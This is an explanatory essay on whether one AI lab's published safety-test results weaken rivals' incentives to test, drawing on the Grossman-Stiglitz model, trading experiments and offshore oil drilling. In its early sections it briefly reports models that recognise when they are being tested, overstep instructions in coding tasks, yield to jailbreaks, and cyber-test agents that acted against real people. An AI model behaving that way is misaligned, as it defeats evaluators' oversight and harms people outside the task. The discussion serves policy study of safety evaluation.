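# The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox and AI safety testing: whether one lab's published results weaken other labs' reasons to test

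## What safety evaluations produce and who can use the results

The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz set out in 1980, is that if market prices reveal everything informed traders know, nobody has a reason to pay for information. A similar problem could arise among the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers or labs. These companies pay to test how dangerous a new model is before they release it, and they publish many of the results. Competitors can read the results for free and may do less testing of their own. Whether they do depends on what the tests produce and how much of it another company can use.

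### What developers test

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do or tends to do something dangerous, or whether its safeguards hold. Developers report the results in a system card, a document released with the model that also describes its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes examples of each kind of test.

Capability tests measure what the model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. OpenAI tests for help with biological and chemical weapons, for cyber attacks, and for the ability to speed up AI research. One biology test has 322 questions about virus experiments that have gone wrong. Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 percent. In a cyber test, OpenAI's staff told the model to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no expert advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version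 that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release.

A model that can attack a browser may never do so without being asked, so developers also test for harmful tendencies. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and counted how often a model seriously overstepped its instructions. GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

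Evaluators test safeguards by looking for ways around them, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. Such weaknesses are common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems already in use.

Test results can change how a company releases a model. Many labs have a safety framework, a published policy on which test results require which safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, and several companies added safeguards to new models that year because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to build biological weapons. Such inconclusive findings are typical. Models increasingly recognise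 when they are being tested, and OpenAI treats its capability scores as a lower bound.

### Who does the testing and what it costs

The labs run many of these tests themselves and bring in outsiders for others. For GPT-6 Astra, the security company Irregular tested cyber skills, the non-profit SecureBio tested biology, and four private firms searched for jailbreaks. Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The center, then called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still works through voluntary agreements.

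The British institute also depends on companies' goodwill, because it has no legal power to make them hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*.

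No lab publishes the full cost of its testing, but the known expenses include skilled labour and some test material. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates for one biology test and 12 for another to measure how well people do on them. Another 14 outside experts advised on what scores should count as alarming. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a harder cyber test would require unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

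Computing costs are easier to estimate. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, not counting the computing for the attacking models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices an hour on a weaker chip at $1.50 and on a stronger one at $2.50, so this part probably cost between $300,000 and $500,000. That is far less than the $50 million to $100 million the same article gives for training a frontier model, but it is a lot for a university or a non-profit.

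Computing costs also grow as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* varied the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) available for each cyber task. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably finish tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they could reliably finish tasks that take about 14 hours. A developer that saves money on testing therefore gets a result that is both imprecise and falsely reassuring.

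Labs are short of chips, so the computing power they use for safety research is worth more to them than its hourly price. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) says that this computing power neither serves customers nor advances the frontier. The paper's model assumes a starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research. These are not any lab's actual figures.

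Waiting for test results also postpones a lab's revenue and gives competitors time to catch up, and outside testers seem to be getting less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the testing periods that companies and testers have disclosed. It was compiled with an AI model's help and some spot checks. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, spent three weeks on GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. In early 2026 the British institute had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of that model because developing the experiments would have taken too long. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. Many releases come with no disclosed testing period, so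 these cases may not be typical.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute stopped its riskiest cyber tests and spent weeks on tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

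### Where the results go

System cards are the main public source of evaluation results, but they leave out some information. OpenAI says the safeguards section of its GPT-6 Astra card summarizes an internal report, which contains further details that might help attackers. It showed its detailed biological attack scenarios to selected outside experts but did not publish them. It also withheld the names of the products the model broke into, because some may still be vulnerable.

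Companies also have a commercial reason to keep some safety research from competitors, because it makes models more capable, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) observed in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, of which nine were about safety evaluations.

Other results reach only a few readers. Government institutes learn a great deal about individual models but publish only part of it. The British institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of over 30 models but gave aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Competitors can use it to see where the industry is heading, but not how a particular company's model performed. Labs also exchange some information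 directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

Even a public result may be hard to build on. Test scores often appear as a single number, without the prompts, software and settings used to produce it. Hugging Face describes labs, academics and auditors each paying for largely the same runs because they can't reuse one another's raw output. Its examples are general benchmarks, not safety tests, but they show that publishing a result does not necessarily save the next tester money.

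### What a rival can reuse

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate as an example. If people can be kept from using a good that isn't used up, such as a subscription journal, it is a club good. A published test result is close to a public good, while a result that two labs share in confidence is a club good.

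Publication creates a spillover, which is an effect on someone who had no part in the decision to publish. A lab free-rides when it uses information that another party paid for instead of paying for its own. One developer's published information crowds out another's testing if it causes the other to test less, and crowds it in if it causes the other to test more. A spillover may do neither, since a lab can learn from a rival's system card without changing how much it tests.

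How much other labs can use a result depends largely on what kind of information it is. A model-specific result is a finding about one model. For instance, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could solve 86 of 226 challenges in a test of attacks on real software and hardware. A rival lab learns from this roughly what the best models can do, but its own model has different training and safeguards and might solve 40 of the challenges or 120.

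Model-independent information, such as test methods, risk scenarios and known types of failure, applies to many models. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on SEC-bench Pro, a public test in which a model has to find flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. OpenAI's staff noticed that the automatic grader often could not identify which flaw the model had found, so they built a better grader and told the test's maintainer about it. Any lab can use that improvement on any model without having to discover the problem itself.

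Model-independent information is therefore much easier for rivals to reuse, but a lab that adopts a competitor's method still has to run it, and may run more tests because each one now takes less work. If labs free-ride at all, they are more likely to do so by relying on others to develop new tests and developing fewer themselves.

Public tests also become less useful over time, which makes them an imperfect public good. Once the questions and answers are online, they can end up in the training data of later models. In one task from a public cyber test, GPT-6 Astra failed using the software flaw it had been given, then succeeded using a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI considers one of its biology tests uncontaminated because the test has not been published.

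### Why a developer might test too little

Developers might test too little because they free-ride on other developers' results, because most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, or because they prefer not to know whether their model is dangerous. An invented example shows how these explanations differ.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would do $100 million of damage unless the developer adds a safeguard that costs $10 million. A test that shows for certain whether the model is dangerous costs $1 million. If the developer has to pay for all the damage, it will add the safeguard without a test, at a cost of $10 million. With a test, it adds the safeguard only if the model proves dangerous, which costs $3 million on average. The value of a test is the expected saving from seeing the result before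 deciding. Here that is $7 million, which is more than the test costs, so the developer tests.

Now a competitor reports that a very similar model is dangerous, and the developer raises its own estimate to 95 percent. Because it will almost certainly need the safeguard, the value of a test falls to $500,000, and the developer buys the safeguard without testing. Skipping the test arguably does no harm here. A reassuring report can also lead the developer to skip the test. If the report lowers the estimate to 1 percent, the value of a test is $900,000, and the developer releases the model with neither test nor safeguard. That is a serious mistake if the two models are less alike than they seemed. Relying on other labs' results also fails if every lab waits for another to test first.

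If instead the developer would bear only $5 million of the damage and the public the rest, it would not spend $10 million on the safeguard even for a model it knew was dangerous. A test result could not change its decision, so the test would be worth nothing to it, whatever its competitors published.

Finally, if a safety framework obliged this same developer to add the safeguard after a bad result, the developer would turn down even a free test. It would expect to spend $3 million on the safeguard if it tested, compared with losing $1.5 million from its share of the damage if it didn't.

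Writers on AI policy often treat the first two explanations as one. Blomquist and colleagues argue both that markets may provide too little safety because a company pays for it while others get much of the benefit, and that companies may rely on one another's safety investments. The first argument would hold even if there were only one AI company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates the explanations more clearly. It lists spillovers from safety research as one problem and, as a second, the possibility that a developer could not pay for a catastrophe it caused, which limits how much it stands to lose. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and he recommends compulsory insurance, but the distinction does not depend on that proposal.

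There is little direct evidence that labs avoid unwelcome results. Bad results do burden them. After OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold in its safety framework, for cyber attacks, it encrypted stored copies of the model, paused internal work that did not meet the new rules and added monitoring to customers' use at what it called "significant compute cost". But OpenAI still ran the tests and announced the rating at the top of its system card. Outside testers may feel more pressure to avoid unwelcome results. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Anthropic's refusal to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 could be an attempt to avoid unwelcome results, but outsiders can't distinguish that from a wish to save time.

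The distinction matters for disclosure rules. If labs test too little because they rely on each other's results, it may help to delay publication, share the costs or require each lab to test its own model. If they test too little because the harm falls on others, holding back results would not make them test more and would deprive the public of a warning. If labs fear what they might find, a rule that imposes heavy consequences for bad results could reduce testing unless it also makes testing compulsory. The question for each case, in AI and in older industries, is therefore whether one company's information changed how much another company tested, and in which direction, or whether the other company would have tested too little anyway.

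## Stock prices: the Grossman-Stiglitz model

The stock market is the easiest place to calculate how one party's information affects what others will pay for their own research. In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama described efficient markets as ones in which prices always fully reflect available information. Grossman and Stiglitz objected, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, that somebody has to collect the information first, and that collecting it costs money. A trader who researches a company recovers this cost only by buying underpriced shares or selling overpriced ones. If prices already reflected everything the research could find, no such shares would exist.

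Their 1980 paper therefore describes a market in which prices reveal only part of what informed traders know. Everyone else can use that part, while the informed traders profit from the rest just enough to cover the cost of their research. The model shows how large each part is and what happens when traders can infer more from the price.

### What the price reveals

Traders in the model divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one, such as a company's shares. To keep the algebra short, suppose the safe asset simply returns the money put into it. Each share pays

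u = θ + ε

where θ (theta) is the part of the payoff that research can discover and ε (epsilon) is the part that nobody can know in advance. Both vary randomly and independently of each other, following the bell curve of a normal distribution. Any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c. The traders are all alike at the start, so an informed trader is simply one who has paid. The share of traders who pay is λ (lambda).

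Traders dislike risk, and the number a measures how much. The model values a final wealth of W at −e^(−aW), a standard formula under which the number of shares people want does not depend on how rich they are. At a price P, an informed trader wants to hold

(θ − P) / (a × var ε)

shares. Here var ε is the variance of ε, a measure of how widely it varies. The trader buys more when the expected payoff is far above the price, and less when the share is risky or the trader is cautious. Uninformed traders follow the same rule, but they have to guess the payoff from the price alone, and they face more risk because the guess may be wrong.

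They can guess quite well, because they have learned from long experience how prices and payoffs are related. A high price suggests that informed traders have found good news, but it could also mean that few shares are for sale. The supply of shares per trader, x, varies randomly, and uninformed traders can't see it. Some owners might have to sell because they need cash, for example, whatever they think of the company. This random supply is the noise in the model, which stops observers from working out other people's information exactly.

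The price settles where the traders' total demand equals supply:

λ × (informed demand) + (1 − λ) × (uninformed demand) = x

Uninformed demand depends only on the price, so anyone who sees the price can calculate it and subtract it. What remains is a mixture of θ and supply that nobody can separate further without paying. Written in terms of θ, the price reveals

w = θ − (a × var ε / λ) × (x − average x)

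which is the truth plus an error. The error shrinks as λ grows. When more people trade on θ, good or bad news moves the price further, while the accidents of supply stay the same size.

Grossman and Stiglitz measure the informativeness of the price by ρ² (rho squared), the squared correlation between the price and θ. It is the share of the variation in θ that someone could explain by looking at the price. At 0 the price reveals nothing, and at 1 it reveals everything an informed trader knows. From the formula for w,

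ρ² = var θ / (var θ + (a × var ε / λ)² × var x)

so the price becomes more informative when more traders pay for research and less informative when supply is more erratic.

### How many traders pay

Research becomes less rewarding as more people do it, and Grossman and Stiglitz give two reasons. The price passes more of the findings to people who have not paid. Informed traders also make money by dealing with people who know less, and as their own number grows, there are fewer such people for each of them to deal with. In the version of the model that they solve, however, λ affects the comparison only through the price. The expected utility of an informed trader divided by that of an uninformed one is

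e^(ac) × √(var(u given θ) / var(u given P))

All utilities in this model are negative, so a ratio below 1 means that informed traders do better. The term e^(ac) raises the ratio because informed traders have paid c, and the square root lowers it because they face less uncertainty than someone who knows only the price.

An informed trader still faces the unknowable part of the payoff, with variance var ε. An uninformed trader also faces whatever the price fails to reveal about θ, so the total is var ε + (1 − ρ²) × var θ. If informed traders do better at some value of λ, more people pay, the price reveals more, and the advantage shrinks. If uninformed traders do better, some of the informed stop paying. The market is in equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by switching, when both groups do equally well and the ratio is 1. Squaring it and rearranging gives

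e^(2ac) = 1 + n(1 − ρ²)

where n = var θ / var ε. This number measures the quality of the research by comparing what it can discover with what it can't. One more step gives the central result:

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

The left side is the part of the research findings that the price does not reveal. The right side is how much must stay unrevealed for research to be worth paying for. That amount is higher when information is more expensive or traders are more cautious, and lower when the research is better.

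If a = 1, c = 0.1, and θ and ε each have a variance of 1, then n = 1 and e^0.2 is about 1.22. The hidden part is therefore about 0.22, so the price reveals roughly 78 percent of the variation in θ. If the variance of supply is 0.04, about 38 percent of traders pay.

With the same numbers, demand for research falls quickly as more traders learn θ. A trader would pay up to 0.35 to learn θ if nobody else knew it, up to 0.29 if 10 percent of traders knew it, and up to 0.20 if 20 percent did. At 38 percent, the most another trader would pay equals the actual cost of 0.10, so no more traders buy. If everyone else knew θ, the last trader would pay only 0.02.

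Now suppose the variance of supply drops from 0.04 to 0.01. This variance does not appear in the central result, so ρ² stays at 0.78, but the share of traders who buy information halves to about 0.19. Steadier supply makes the price easier to read, so some traders stop buying information. That makes the price less clear again, and this continues until the price reveals as much as it did before. Grossman and Stiglitz called the exact offset remarkable.

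This is pure crowding out, and it leaves the public no better informed. But it is not obviously a loss, because half of the traders who used to pay for information have saved their money, and the price is as informative as before.

Other changes to the example do affect what the price reveals:

| Example | Share who pay (λ) | Informativeness (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case (a = 1, c = 0.1, n = 1, supply variance 0.04) | 0.38 | 0.78 |
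| Steadier supply (variance 0.01) | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Research costs twice as much (c = 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Traders twice as cautious (a = 2) | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Better research (n = 3, same total variance of the payoff) | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Cautious traders buy research slightly more often than traders in the starting case, but the price reveals much less. They take smaller positions, so their information affects the price less. The number of people who pay for information is therefore a poor guide to how much the public learns from them.

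Better research is worth more to the traders who buy it, but more of it also leaks to those who don't. In this example the leak has the larger effect, so fewer traders buy the research even though it has improved and costs the same. If the research had been much worse to begin with (n below about 0.74), a small improvement would have increased the number of buyers.

### Why the market needs noise

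Suppose the supply of shares is fixed and everyone knows it, so there is no noise. If some traders are informed, the price changes only when θ changes, and anyone can infer θ exactly from the price. Each informed trader is one of a vast number, so each expects the price to reveal just as much without their own contribution. Each could therefore trade just as well without buying information, so all of them want to stop paying for it.

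If nobody is informed, the price carries no information about θ, so a single trader who paid for research would know something no one else did. In the example, this would be worth 0.35 to the trader and cost 0.10, so somebody would pay. The market therefore cannot settle, whether some traders are informed or none are. This is the first half of the paper's Theorem 5, which holds whenever research is cheap enough to be worth buying for a trader who alone has it, or formally, when e^(ac) < √(1 + n). If research costs more, nobody buys it and the market is stable.

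According to the theorem's second half, there is also no equilibrium if research reveals the payoff perfectly, even when supply is random. Shares would then carry no risk for an informed trader, who would buy or sell enormous amounts whenever the price differed from the payoff. This trading would push the price to the payoff, so everyone could learn the payoff from the price.

Real markets would probably never reach this point. With a supply variance of only 0.0001, about 2 percent of traders in the example would still pay, and the price would still reveal 78 percent. But nearly all traders would have the same beliefs, and traders with the same beliefs and similar holdings have little reason to trade. Grossman and Stiglitz expected such a market to close for lack of trade before its equilibrium disappeared. They also noticed that opening new markets can remove noise. If a second asset depends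 on the same payoff, uninformed traders can also learn about θ from its price, and the two prices together may reveal it fully.

The proof assumes so many traders that no single one affects the price. Muendler (2005), in *The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argues that this assumption, not full disclosure, rules out an equilibrium. With any finite number of investors, someone who considers not paying for research must account for the information disappearing from the price. Buying research then in effect shares the information with everyone, and the question is whether anyone will buy it.

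In Muendler's model, whether anyone buys research depends on what investors can do with the news. Public news makes a share less risky to hold, which raises its average price and lowers the return investors can expect from it. If investors can only shift money between shares and safe bonds, the lower return outweighs the benefit of the news and nobody buys the research. If they can also change how much they save, an investor with a roughly average holding of shares gains on balance, and exactly one investor pays for the research. Both outcomes are stable, and both are efficient in the economist's sense that no change could help one investor without hurting another.

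Grossman and Stiglitz left the question of whether more research benefits society to future work, writing near the end of their paper that "we have said nothing regarding the social benefits of information." Research can pay an informed trader more than it is worth to society, because some of the trader's profit comes at other traders' expense. It can also pay less than it is worth, for instance if companies use accurate share prices to decide where to invest. The 1980 paper shows that perfectly informative prices can't last when information is costly, but it gives no reason to subsidize research or to keep results secret.

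### What happens in the laboratory

Economists have tested these ideas by letting volunteers trade for money. In *Market for Information*, Sunder (1992) sold information about an asset's uncertain dividend before or alongside trading in the asset. In one version, a fixed number of highest bidders received the information. Its price fell close to zero, and trading in the asset was closer to the prediction that prices reveal all the information than to the prediction that traders learn nothing from prices. In the other version, Sunder set a fairly high price for the information, and the number of buyers tended to adjust until informed traders could recover that price, as the equal-returns condition requires.

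The auction result is more striking, but unlike most markets, the auction offered a fixed amount of information for sale even when bidders would pay almost nothing for it. Information therefore kept reaching the market after bidders had lost the incentive to pay for it. Where producing information costs money, nobody would produce it for a price near zero.

Information is also easy to copy when everyone trades on one open exchange. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and Yang (2017), in *Costly Information Acquisition in Decentralized Markets*, instead had people trade in private pairs, with orders only the two parties could see. They ran five sessions of about three hours, each with 14 to 18 participants. Each session repeated the same situation for ten or eleven rounds. A round usually began with an auction of imperfect hints about the asset's value, followed by two periods of trading. In the first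 session, four people normally began with a hint and the other 12 bid for three more.

These participants, unlike Sunder's, remained willing to pay. Uninformed participants bid more when few others were informed, which is closer to what Grossman and Stiglitz would expect. The theory the experiment tested had predicted the opposite, crowding in, because traders who know that others are buying information should have more reason to buy it too. Participants who won a hint earned more than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically detectable after subtracting the hint's cost. With only five sessions, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

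Other experiments suggest that people buy too much information, at least at first. Huber, Angerer and Kirchler (2010), in *Experimental asset markets with endogenous choice of costly asymmetric information*, offered traders five levels of information, four of which cost money. Traders who bought nothing earned the highest net returns. Those with a moderate amount did worst, even before deducting what they had paid. With practice, participants learned to buy either everything or nothing. Prices were also less accurate when information cost more, as the 1980 model predicts.

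Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2018), in *Information (non)aggregation in markets with costly signal acquisition*, varied the cost of information across six versions of an experimental market. Information improved participants' trading, but not by enough to cover its cost, so they bought more than was worthwhile. Prices also failed to combine what different traders had learned, so the market passed on less information than the theory assumes. Both findings make complete free-riding look less likely than it does in theory.

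*Costly Information Acquisition, Social Networks, and Asset Prices* (Halim, Riyanto and Roy, 2019) reports the experiment that most closely resembles publishing test results. Traders could buy signals about an asset's value, and in some markets a communication network passed each purchased signal on to the buyer's neighbours. Sharing reduced purchases because participants were tempted to rely on what their neighbours had bought. Sharing also increased trading, and prices reflected the available information better. But less information was available, so prices were no more informative about the asset's value.

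That resembles the example in which steadier supply halves the number of buyers and leaves ρ² unchanged, although here information spread through a network as well as through prices. Traders still earned more after costs when they shared information, and total welfare was higher, because they spent less on signals. Crowding out therefore left the group better off, but that conclusion depends on who is in the group. The welfare total covered only people who took part in the market, and no outsider was harmed when the traders knew less than they could have.

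People do not always buy less information when they get some for free. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues describe an experiment without a market. Participants won money if they correctly guessed whether a jar was red or blue. Of the jar's 100 balls, 60 matched its colour. Participants received four free draws and could buy up to five more, each of which reduced the prize. The full paper, *Free Information Acquisition* (2023), reports that when one colour was more likely from the start, promising people free draws later led them to buy more, as its theory had predicted.

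This can happen because a small amount of evidence may be useless by itself. Suppose red starts out ten times as likely as blue. Each blue ball makes blue 1.5 times as likely relative to red, so a participant should switch to blue only if blue balls outnumber red ones by at least six. Neither five bought draws nor four free ones can produce that margin, but all nine together can, if at least eight are blue. Expecting free draws can therefore make bought draws worth having. In the Grossman-Stiglitz model free information can't have this effect, because research reveals θ completely and the price reveals only part of it.

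### From traders to AI developers

An AI developer that reads a competitor's system card is in some ways like a trader who reads a price. The more the developer can learn about its own model from the card, the less it gains from running its own tests. The Grossman-Stiglitz model also raises the possibility that clearer publication will lead labs to test less, so that the industry ends up knowing no more than before. However, the model covers only free-riding, because its traders bear their own losses and have no reason to avoid bad news.

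Another difference is that every trader in the Grossman-Stiglitz model wants to know the same θ, while each lab needs to know about its own AI model. Some findings do carry over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent assessments of AI companies, predicts that insights from the most advanced systems will inform tests and safeguards for less capable models that may later pose similar risks. But if the dangers of two models had a correlation of 0.8, even a perfect report on one would explain only 64 percent of the variation in the other's danger. In the worked example, traders keep buying research until the price explains 78 percent of the variation in θ. The figure of 0.8 is invented and labs are not traders, but differences between models preserve some of the incentive to test.

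Labs come closest to studying the same thing when they test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, because each then receives findings about its own products. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes as a limitation that the models were already public. The results could lead to better safeguards but came too late to affect the original release decision.

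A second difference is that a trader's research is profitable only if some of it stays hidden from others, whereas a lab's test can be worthwhile even if everyone reads the result, because the lab still learns whether it needs a safeguard. There are also only a few frontier developers, so Muendler's finite group of investors is a better comparison than the infinite number of traders in the 1980 paper. A lab that decides not to test can't assume that the same information will appear anyway. For both reasons, Theorem 5 does not apply to AI developers. Full disclosure could leave one lab testing while the others read its results, and that arrangement could last. However, each lab might wait for another to go first, a problem that oil companies also face.

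Traders also can't use their information without moving the price, but a lab can run a test, act on the result and tell nobody, so it can protect its findings without giving up testing. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models labs whose warnings about dangerous capabilities also reveal something about how far their research has come, and finds that the more advanced labs withhold warnings more often. If labs worry about helping competitors, they may therefore stop publishing before they stop testing. A rule that forces them to publish would make system cards more like prices and bring the incentives closer to those in the 1980 model.

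| In the 1980 model | Among AI developers | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The discoverable part of the payoff, θ | How dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards work | Breaks in part: traders all study one asset, while labs study different models |
| The cost of research, c | Staff, computing power and delay | Mostly, though labs can reuse one another's methods |
| The share of traders who pay, λ | The number of labs that run their own tests | Loosely: labs are few, and each one's choice affects what the others can learn |
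| The price | System cards and other published results | Breaks: prices leak information, while labs choose what to publish |
| Noise from random supply | Missing details, imprecise tests and differences between models | In part: labs create some of this noise deliberately |
| Profit from trading with people who know less | Choosing the right safeguards | Breaks: a test can pay even if every rival knows the result |
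| Informed and uninformed traders do equally well | Labs that test do as well as labs that rely on others | Uncertain: traders start out identical and labs do not |
| Gains and losses fall on the traders | Much of the harm could fall on the public | Breaks: savings from less testing may come at outsiders' expense |

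## Oil wells and drug trials: waiting for a rival's test

A company that leases a tract of seabed can learn about it by drilling an exploration well, which costs millions of dollars, or by waiting for a neighbour to drill. Oil deposits tend to cluster, so a well on the next tract is good evidence about the company's own. Each company would therefore like its neighbour to drill first.

### A waiting game between two companies

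*The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) works through this problem for two companies with neighbouring leases in the Gulf of Mexico. A company loses its lease if it hasn't started exploring within five years, or 20 quarters, and drilling a well takes about one quarter. The example uses rough averages from real leases, in 1972 dollars. Drilling immediately is worth $3.65 million after costs, a well costs $1.5 million, and half of all wells find nothing worth producing.

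If the neighbour drills first and finds nothing, the company can save $1.5 million by not drilling. This happens half the time, so seeing the neighbour's result is worth about $750,000. Waiting for one quarter costs about 1 percent of $3.65 million in lost interest, or $36,500. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the neighbour will drill during that quarter is more than about 5 percent.

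If each company were certain that the other was about to drill, both would wait, and if each were certain that the other would not, both would drill. The game settles when each company drills with just enough probability, q, to leave the other indifferent:

V = β × (qW + (1 − q)V)

Here V is the value of drilling now, W is the value of the lease once the neighbour has drilled, and β is the value today of a dollar received next quarter. Solving for q gives

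q = (1 − β)V / (β(W − V))

which is about 0.05 when β is 0.99. There is then a 15 percent chance that neither company drills before the last quarter. At that point both drill at once, and neither learns anything from the other. A single owner of both tracts would drill one immediately and decide about the other a quarter later. Two companies could do the same if they agreed on who should go first, but each would prefer to go second.

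The result depends on companies losing little by waiting. With these figures, a company that lost more than about 17 percent of the project's value by waiting a quarter would drill at once, even if it knew its neighbour was about to drill.

### Drilling in the Gulf of Mexico

Hendricks and Porter compared this prediction with data on 2,255 leases off Texas and Louisiana that the US government auctioned between 1954 and 1979. Companies never explored 24.3 percent of the leases, although they had paid an average of $2.86 million for each of those. This alone is not evidence of free-riding, because a single owner in the two-tract example would also leave about a quarter of the tracts undrilled. If the first well were dry, the owner would have no reason to drill the second.

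The timing is more revealing, because companies rushed to drill before the deadline, as the waiting game predicts. Where the government had sold more than 20 tracts in an area in the same year, companies drilled 32 percent of them in the first year of the lease. They drilled 23 percent of the remaining tracts in the second year, 15 percent in the third, 17 percent in the fourth and 30 percent in the fifth. Drilling picked up again even though the less promising tracts were left, so the pattern can't be explained just by companies drilling their best tracts first, though that could account for the early decline. Companies generally weren't waiting for higher oil prices either, since prices barely changed in real terms for most of the period.

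The evidence that companies were learning from their neighbours is weaker. A company's own bid predicted fairly well whether it would drill in the first year but poorly by the fifth, as would be expected if later news had replaced its first impressions. But companies responded more to the number of wells nearby than to the number of successful ones. Hendricks and Porter suggest that news of successes may have reached companies late.

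Companies may have coordinated when an area had few tracts. In areas with ten or fewer, drilling ended before the final year in roughly 65 percent of cases. The areas where it ended early averaged about three tracts, and the others averaged about five. In the large areas, drilling usually continued into the fifth year. Most companies could legally have bid together and planned their drilling jointly, but they interpreted seismic surveys differently and did not want to share expertise that would help them in the next auction. A prospective partner could also free-ride on the other's surveys.

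Drilling can be inefficient for reasons other than free-riding. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency*, show that companies tend to drill too little where prospects look poor and too much where they look good. Bargaining over the benefits of each other's wells can correct the underdrilling but not the overdrilling, because companies still have a reason to hide what they already know.

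### When testing encourages more testing

In the waiting game, each company drills at most once. But often a single test doesn't settle the matter, and companies have to decide after each result whether to continue. Economists study this with the two-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with two levers, one whose average payout is known and one whose average payout isn't. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) modeled several players who each have such a machine and can see one another's results. Each player has an incentive to let the others try the unknown lever.

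The effect is easiest to calculate in a version by Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. One of their examples is a group of health authorities choosing between an established drug and a new one that is either better or useless. The established drug is worth s per year. The new drug is worth g per year on average if it works, and nothing if it doesn't. Its first success proves that it works, and until then the authorities become steadily more pessimistic. If N authorities cooperated, they would give up when the probability that the drug works fell to

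p* = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

where μ is the interest rate divided by the rate at which a working drug produces successes. Authorities that act separately generally stop at the value for N = 1, however many of them there are.

Suppose s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1. Five authorities acting separately give up when the probability that the drug works falls to one in three, while five that cooperate continue until it falls to one in seven. If they all start at 50 percent, the separate authorities abandon a working drug half the time and the cooperating ones only a sixth of the time. Separate authorities can get closer to the cooperative result by taking turns. Each does a little testing, knowing that the next won't start until it has finished.

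An opposing force, which Bolton and Harris call the encouragement effect, can increase testing. A player may test now because a promising result would persuade others to test later, producing results the first player can use. A company with several oil leases might drill one early for this reason. The effect occurs only if a promising result leaves more to learn. It is absent from the drug example, where the only encouraging news is a success that answers the whole question. In Bolton and Harris's model, where evidence accumulates gradually, the effect only partly offsets free-riding.

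The effect may be stronger when companies build on each other's discoveries. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) models exploration that adds to public knowledge and finds that spillovers can lead innovators to explore more, because they expect better innovations to follow. Among AI developers, this is more likely to apply to test methods than to particular models' scores. A lab that publishes a new cyber test may later be able to use a rival's improved version, but rivals have nothing to improve if the lab publishes only its model's score.

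### Secrecy in the North Sea

Regulators can weaken the incentive to wait by letting a company keep its results secret for a time. In Britain's part of the North Sea, an exploration well's results were generally confidential for five years, but the government released results in batches, so in practice they stayed secret for nearly six. Oil companies had resisted any disclosure, and the five-year period was a compromise. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) uses drilling records from 1964 to 1990 to estimate the effects of different confidentiality periods.

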